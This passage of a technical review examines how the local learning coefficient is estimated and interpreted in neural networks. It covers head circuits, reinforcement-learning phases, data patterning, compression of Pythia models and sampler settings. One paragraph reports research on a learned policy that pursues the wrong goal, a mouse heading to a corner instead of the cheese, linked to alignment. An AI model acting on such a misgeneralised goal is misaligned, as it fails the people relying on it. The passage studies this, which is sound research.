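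- Some multigrams moved between layers. At step 8,500 a first-layer head helped complete phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training a second-layer head had taken over. Another first-layer head started with word endings such as the last part of "Fitzgerald" and later switched to brackets.
- A measure of how much one head reads from another began to rise for the multigram heads in the two layers during LM4.
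- Wang and colleagues cut off the first-layer multigram heads from a second-layer head that matches brackets, leaving their other connections in place. By the end of training this did harm when brackets were nested inside each other but had little effect on simple pairs.

They call this cooperation the multigram circuit. The third check is the most direct evidence for the circuit because it changes the connection itself. The LLC pointed to heads whose role had changed, even though ablation gave them the same label at both times.

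### Do other measures show the same things?

Wang and colleagues repeated much of the analysis with the Hessian and with ablation. The trace of the Hessian rose and fell at some of the same times as the LLC, but it did not show the boundary between LM2 and LM3, and it kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had mostly levelled off. It distinguished some types of head, but its curves were noisier than the LLC's, and its results on code were too noisy to interpret. The researchers also tried to estimate the Hessian's rank, the number of curved directions, but drew no conclusion because the result depended too much on the threshold for counting a direction as curved.

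Ablation did better than the LLC. It takes less compute to run and picked out most of the same heads. It also showed that one first-layer head attended to spaces early in training, which the LLC did not make clear. The LLC was better, however, at distinguishing the induction head that specialises in code and the current-token head.

At the end of training, ranking the heads by LLC gave nearly the same order as ranking them by one form of ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text. The Hessian trace also gave a similar order. The LLC therefore adds little to methods that take less compute when the goal is to find the most important heads in a finished model. Its advantage in these experiments came from following the curves through training and from changing the data.

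### Predictions in reinforcement learning

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Timaeus researchers and a colleague at Oxford extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. Regret, the difference between the agent's average reward and the best possible one, replaces the loss. They predicted from the theory that regret should fall in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and that the LLC should rise at each drop. Other researchers had already seen sudden drops in reinforcement learning, so the prediction about the LLC is the stronger test of the theory.

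A neural network learned to play a simple game, moving a mouse around an 11-by-11 grid to find cheese. In 40% of games the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training typically went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the average LLC estimate was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

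Both predictions held, though the researchers had chosen game settings that made all three phases likely. Under some other settings the network skipped the second phase. In every run, the LLC drifted down during the third phase while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, which the researchers had not predicted. They attribute this to training gradually finding simpler ways to represent the same behaviour.

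If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers connect this to AI alignment because a Bayesian learner without enough data can favor a simple policy with the wrong goal over a more complex one with the right goal. It is still unclear how closely this applies to ordinary training.

### Choosing data to change the LLC

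If the LLC influences which solution training finds, changing it should change the outcome. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this by changing the training data. They start from susceptibilities, which measure how fast a quantity such as the LLC changes when one training example gets slightly more weight. A small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the measured quantities by dμ = χ dh, where χ is a table of susceptibilities. To get a desired dμ, they solve for the smallest dh that produces it.

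Wang and Murfet's first experiment used the language model from the stage study. They used the susceptibilities of individual heads to identify the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, then trained new models that gave these tokens zero, normal, double or quadruple weight. With zero weight, induction heads almost never formed. With extra weight, they formed earlier, and models with quadruple weight often had three of them, compared with one or two normally. Wang and Murfet had predicted the direction of these effects, but the experiment is a weak test of the theory because most people would expect a model to learn repetition more slowly if the repeated tokens had zero weight.

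A second experiment, which used the LLC directly, trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly formed. One possible rule, Nested, checks that every bracket closes properly. Another, Equal-Count, checks only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data left out every sequence for which the rules give different answers, such as "))((", so both rules fit it perfectly. The omitted sequences served as a test, on which Nested scores close to 1 and Equal-Count close to 0.

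When two rules have equal loss, a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the lower LLC. Adding examples that raise the LLC of Equal-Count more than that of Nested should therefore favour Nested, and the reverse should favour Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two useful types of sequence. "Almost nested" sequences, which are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, raised the LLC of Nested. "Almost equal" sequences, which have two extra brackets of one kind and tend to have more closing than opening brackets partway through, seemed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

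Wang and Murfet added generated sequences of each type to the data, measured the LLC of existing models on the new data, and trained 100 new models on each version.

| Training data | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean test score of new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
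| More "almost equal" | Rises for Equal-Count | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

The new models shifted towards the intended rule both times. With "almost nested" sequences, the LLC also changed as planned, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. With "almost equal" sequences, the LLC did not change as planned. The free energy formula depends on the difference between the two LLCs, which still moved in favour of Nested, but because Nested became simpler rather than because Equal-Count became more complex. Susceptibilities describe only very small changes in the data, and Wang and Murfet suggest that this change may have been too large for them to predict its effects accurately.

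## Whether the estimates can be trusted in language models

Nobody knows the true LLC of any transformer language model. The tests on deep linear networks cover only models that have no nonlinearities and whose parameters are at or near a minimum of the loss. Researchers therefore have to check the estimates for language models indirectly, against a property that should depend on the LLC and that they can measure without a sampler.

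### Compression as an independent check

One such property is how well a network keeps working after compression. A network that does not need precise parameter values should still work after they are rounded. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect this idea to the LLC with a theorem about codes, then test it on Pythia, a family of openly released language models with checkpoints from throughout training.

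In the theorem, a sender transmits n data points to a receiver who has the same network architecture. The sender first transmits a choice of probability distribution, then the data in a code suited to that distribution. The redundancy R_n is the extra length of the message compared with a code based on the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code of this kind achieves

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

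where λ is the learning coefficient of the true distribution and m its multiplicity.

The code uses a finite set of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can express lies within a tolerance ε of one of them. Distributions that take up more of parameter space get shorter codewords, and by the volume law the codeword for the true distribution has a length of about λ log(1/ε). The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. A smaller tolerance lengthens the codeword without shortening the encoded data much, and a larger one lengthens the encoded data more than it shortens the codeword. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

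The link to practical compression is less rigorous. Quantisation rounds each parameter to a grid with n_q intervals, which takes log₂ n_q bits per parameter. Urdshals and colleagues require one cell of this grid to have no more volume than the low-loss region around the trained parameters. For d parameters, this gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter. The argument is heuristic because a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside the region.

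The researchers tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest n_q that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates generally needed finer grids. Over much of training, n_q rose almost linearly with the LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect linear fit), although the fits exclude some checkpoints.

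Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, checkpoints with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, but adding noise of the same size to every weight gave no clear pattern. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with the LLC.

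The quantisation result makes it unlikely that the estimates are just sampling noise, but it does not show that their values are right, because R² would be the same if every estimate were wrong by the same factor. The heuristic also gives a straight line for log₂ n_q, whereas the fits use n_q itself, though the two can look alike over a short range. The heuristic's bit counts are also far too small. With an LLC of 300, a billion parameters and ε = 0.5, it gives 0.0000003 bits per parameter, so almost all the bits that quantisation needs must come from terms the heuristic leaves out.

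Training time is another possible explanation. The LLC estimates mostly rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted n_q against the training step. The experiment therefore does not show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than training time does. A stronger test would compare models with different LLCs at the same stage of training.

### Sensitivity to the settings

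Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they call these values unrealistic. The settings may explain much of this. The theoretical choice β = 1/log n did not give stable estimates, so they used nβ = 30 with a strong pull, γ = 300. With these settings, a direction with curvature 10 in the earlier quadratic example counts for half its full value, and one with curvature 0.1 counts for 1%. The chains were also short, at 100 or 200 steps compared with 50,000 in the deep linear benchmark. Even so, one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data-centre chip.

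Ji and colleagues calculated the curvature of the components of Pythia-1B, the billion-parameter Pythia model, and used the quadratic formula to work out the estimate at different settings. When nβ/γ increased from 100 to a million, the estimate for a typical component rose about 500-fold.

The usual remedy is to keep the settings fixed and compare the estimates only with each other. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, did this for small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime p. These networks show grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Cullen and colleagues fixed nβ at 30 and γ at 5, and treated the estimates as meaningful only up to an unknown scale.

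They also derived a formula for the LLC of a typical solution in these two-layer networks, λ = ½K(3p − 1), where K is the number of hidden units. The estimates rose linearly with both K and p, as the formula requires. However, this is weak evidence that the sampler measures the LLC, because any measure proportional to the number of parameters would do the same. The network has 3pK parameters, and half of that is almost equal to the formula's value. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896 and half the parameter count is 81,408.

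The changes during training are more informative because the number of parameters stays the same. The average LLC over 100 training runs rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data improved, even though Cullen and colleagues estimated it from training data alone. This fits the idea that the network moves from a complicated solution that memorises to a simpler one that generalises.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

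The LLC is defined at a local minimum w*, but at most checkpoints training is still lowering the loss. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) uses a linear loss to show what can go wrong when w* is not a minimum.

Let g be the gradient. The loss pushes the sampler downhill and the Gaussian pull holds it back, so on average it settles at a distance of (nβ/γ)‖g‖ from the checkpoint. The average loss there is lower by (nβ/γ)‖g‖², and the estimator multiplies this by nβ:

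λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is −100. Urdshals and colleagues used a low nβ and a high γ, which give −0.03 for the same gradient but also make slight curvature hard to detect.

Another approach is to avoid using the loss at the checkpoint. Cai builds on an estimator that Imai proposed in 2019:

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)].

The learning coefficient λ can be estimated from the variance of the loss because, under the volume law, the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with variance λ/(nβ)². Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so this estimator doesn't require knowing the minimum loss. Imai proved that it converges to the learning coefficient under the theory's usual assumptions.

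The variance estimator does not solve the problem of the slope, though. For the straight slope, it gives +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is the same size as before but positive, so it looks like a valid LLC even though the loss has no curvature and no minimum.

Small batches also add error to this estimator. Random differences between batches average out of a mean loss, but they add to the variance, which the estimator multiplies by (nβ)². Cai corrects for this by evaluating several independent batches at each point the sampler visits, using the spread between them to estimate the noise, and subtracting it from the variance. On average, this gives exactly the variance of the true loss along the sampler's path, provided that these batches are separate from those that move the sampler. The correction does not help if the sampler explores the wrong region.

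Cai tried the method on five training runs of a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In all five runs, the corrected estimate fell until the middle of training and then rose, while the uncorrected estimate fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Noise can therefore reverse the order of two checkpoints even when the settings are the same. But there are no exact values for these networks, so the later rise could reflect a change in slope as well as in complexity.

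Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the loss. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to measure how far a perturbed model's predictions are from the checkpoint's. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum of the new loss. The estimate then describes how sensitive the model's current predictions are to changes in its parameters, whether or not those predictions are good.

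### How far the sampler moves

An LLC estimate should also be local, meaning the sampler must stay near the trained parameters. Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B with strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", where the model must predict the right closing bracket. They counted a set of parameters as local if it barely changed the model's predictions. Among other conditions, accuracy could change by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix could move by more than half its typical size.

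Ji and colleagues ran plain SGLD with standard settings (γ = 100 and nβ = 636 or 1,700) on the whole model and on five of its components, at four checkpoints. With the smaller step size, the weights typically ended about three times their own typical size away from where they started, and with the larger one, about seven times. None of the chains ended inside the local region. These runs used the ordinary prediction loss, and at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative at every setting where they report the count. At the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172 for the lower nβ and −544 for the higher one. The estimates were negative because the sampler was in effect training the model on the bracket task, so the loss fell below its starting value.

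Part of the problem is that Pythia-1B never trained specifically on bracket strings, so its parameters are not a minimum for that task. The same can happen with any data-refined LLC. Urdshals and colleagues used a different version of SGLD and measured the loss on Pythia's own training data, so the negative values don't carry over to their study. The distances may be a problem there too, because a long enough chain spreads by about 1/√γ in a flat direction. For γ = 300, that is roughly 2.4 times the typical weight in Pythia-1B.

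A stronger pull does not solve this. Ji and colleagues would need a γ of about 700,000 to keep the weights within 5% of their typical size, and the samples would then mainly reflect the pull.

Samples from far away can still produce a smooth and plausible curve. In another set of runs, with a much weaker pull, the sampler usually damaged the whole model so badly that the average sampled loss was high at every checkpoint. The estimate was then close to a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss, and its correlation with the negative of that loss was 0.99. An LLC curve from such a sampler rises during training largely because the loss falls. The falling loss explains the curve less well after step 2,000, when the loss changes more slowly.

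### What a local estimate measures

To get local estimates for a panel of 33 components, Ji and colleagues drew random displacements directly and kept only those inside the region. They also measured the curvature for all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which are non-attention layers) at all 154 checkpoints, and used it to calculate the quadratic part of the estimate.

Inside the region, the estimate was almost entirely this quadratic part, which is the soft count of curved directions from the quadratic example. At nβ/γ = 10,000, everything beyond curvature typically contributed 0.032% of the estimate.

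Ji and colleagues found that this count never levelled off. At high settings, it grew about fourfold each time nβ/γ rose tenfold. They therefore found no true LLC, which is the value at which the estimate stops changing.

These estimates for Pythia-1B show no sign of the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from a count of curved directions. The LLC itself could still depend on more than curvature, because it is defined in the limit where ε goes to zero, and these measurements stop short of that limit. At larger distances the difference was clearer, reaching 44% of the quadratic estimate for one MLP, but at those distances the samples left the region where predictions barely change.

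The grokking study seems to point the other way, but its result can be explained without higher-order degeneracy. After the networks had generalised, the LLC kept falling while the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures, rose. A soft rank can also fall while the trace rises, if some directions become flat and the remaining ones become steeper. Cullen and colleagues interpret their result in much this way.

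### Comparison with a known circuit

Even if the estimate only measures curvature, it could still show which components matter. To test this, Ji and colleagues first used methods other than the LLC to identify the circuit that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets. It has 26 components, which encode the brackets, keep a record of those still open and choose the one to close. When they removed the directions that carry this record from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58% and 63%.

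At the final checkpoint, they compared the LLC estimates of all 144 components with the effect of ablating each one. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree, was 0.64. For brackets in natural text it was only 0.16, but that sample had 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for it. They made this comparison at nβ/γ = 10, where the estimate ranks components in almost the same order as the Fisher trace, the sum of a component's curvatures. The 0.64 therefore mainly shows how total curvature relates to the effect of ablation.

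They also asked whether a component's curvature and importance change at the same time during training. The table gives median rank correlations between changes in each measure and changes in the effect of ablation, after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. The last column uses the median ablation effect for all components in place of each component's own. Output sensitivity is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly.

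| Measure | All 144 | 26 in the circuit | Other 118 | All 144, against the median component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of curved directions (nβ/γ = 1,000,000) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Output sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace follows the median component almost as well as it follows its own component, so most of its 0.51 reflects a trend across the whole model. The count is more specific to each component, but it hardly follows the components in the circuit. Output sensitivity does best, as expected, since it measures the effect of a very small ablation.

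The LLC can stay the same while a component becomes more important to a model's predictions. Suppose a model's output is sθ plus random noise with variance 1, and the trained value of θ is 1. Setting θ to zero changes the predictions by a KL divergence of s²/2, which grows if training increases s, but the LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero s.

Ji and colleagues list several limits of their study, including that it covers one model and one artificial task, mostly with one batch of inputs. Their choice of units for the weights also affects the results. When they let every weight vary by the same absolute amount, rather than in proportion to its typical size, the correlation with ablation rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on artificial brackets and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. This also changed how far the weights moved, so the units may not explain the whole difference.

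### When the order can be trusted

A common defence of the estimates is that their order matters more than their values. This works if a change of settings raises or lowers all the estimates together, but it need not do so. Suppose network A has 10 directions with curvature 1 and network B has 100 directions with curvature 0.01. The quadratic formula gives:

| nβ/γ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
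| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 45.5 |
| True LLC | 5 | 50 |

A looks more complex at the lower setting because its total curvature is higher, while B looks more complex at the higher setting because it has more curved directions. Keeping the setting at 1 for both networks would consistently give the wrong answer.

In Pythia-1B, doubling or halving nβ, or the distance over which the weights could vary, left the ranking of 18 components almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.975. In the SGLD runs with the weak pull, averaging only the later samples instead of all of them nearly doubled typical estimates, but the two rankings had a median correlation of 0.994. Those chains had left the local region, however, so a stable ranking does not show that the sampler is measuring the LLC.

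Comparisons over training are less reliable because the weights grow. Ji and colleagues measured the Fisher trace of seven components in two ways, scaling the displacements to the weights at either the final or the current checkpoint. The two curves for the same component had a median rank correlation of only 0.60. A fixed γ involves a similar choice, since the same displacement is a larger relative change when the weights are small.

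The evidence therefore best supports comparing components of the same type within one checkpoint, or nearby checkpoints of one model, using the same data and settings. The ranking of the estimates should also hold when nβ and γ change by large factors, and a trend over training should remain after accounting for the loss and the size of the weights. Comparisons between models of different sizes have much less support. Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler step size of 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.000003 for the largest, so a difference between the two models' estimates could come from the sampler as well as from the models.
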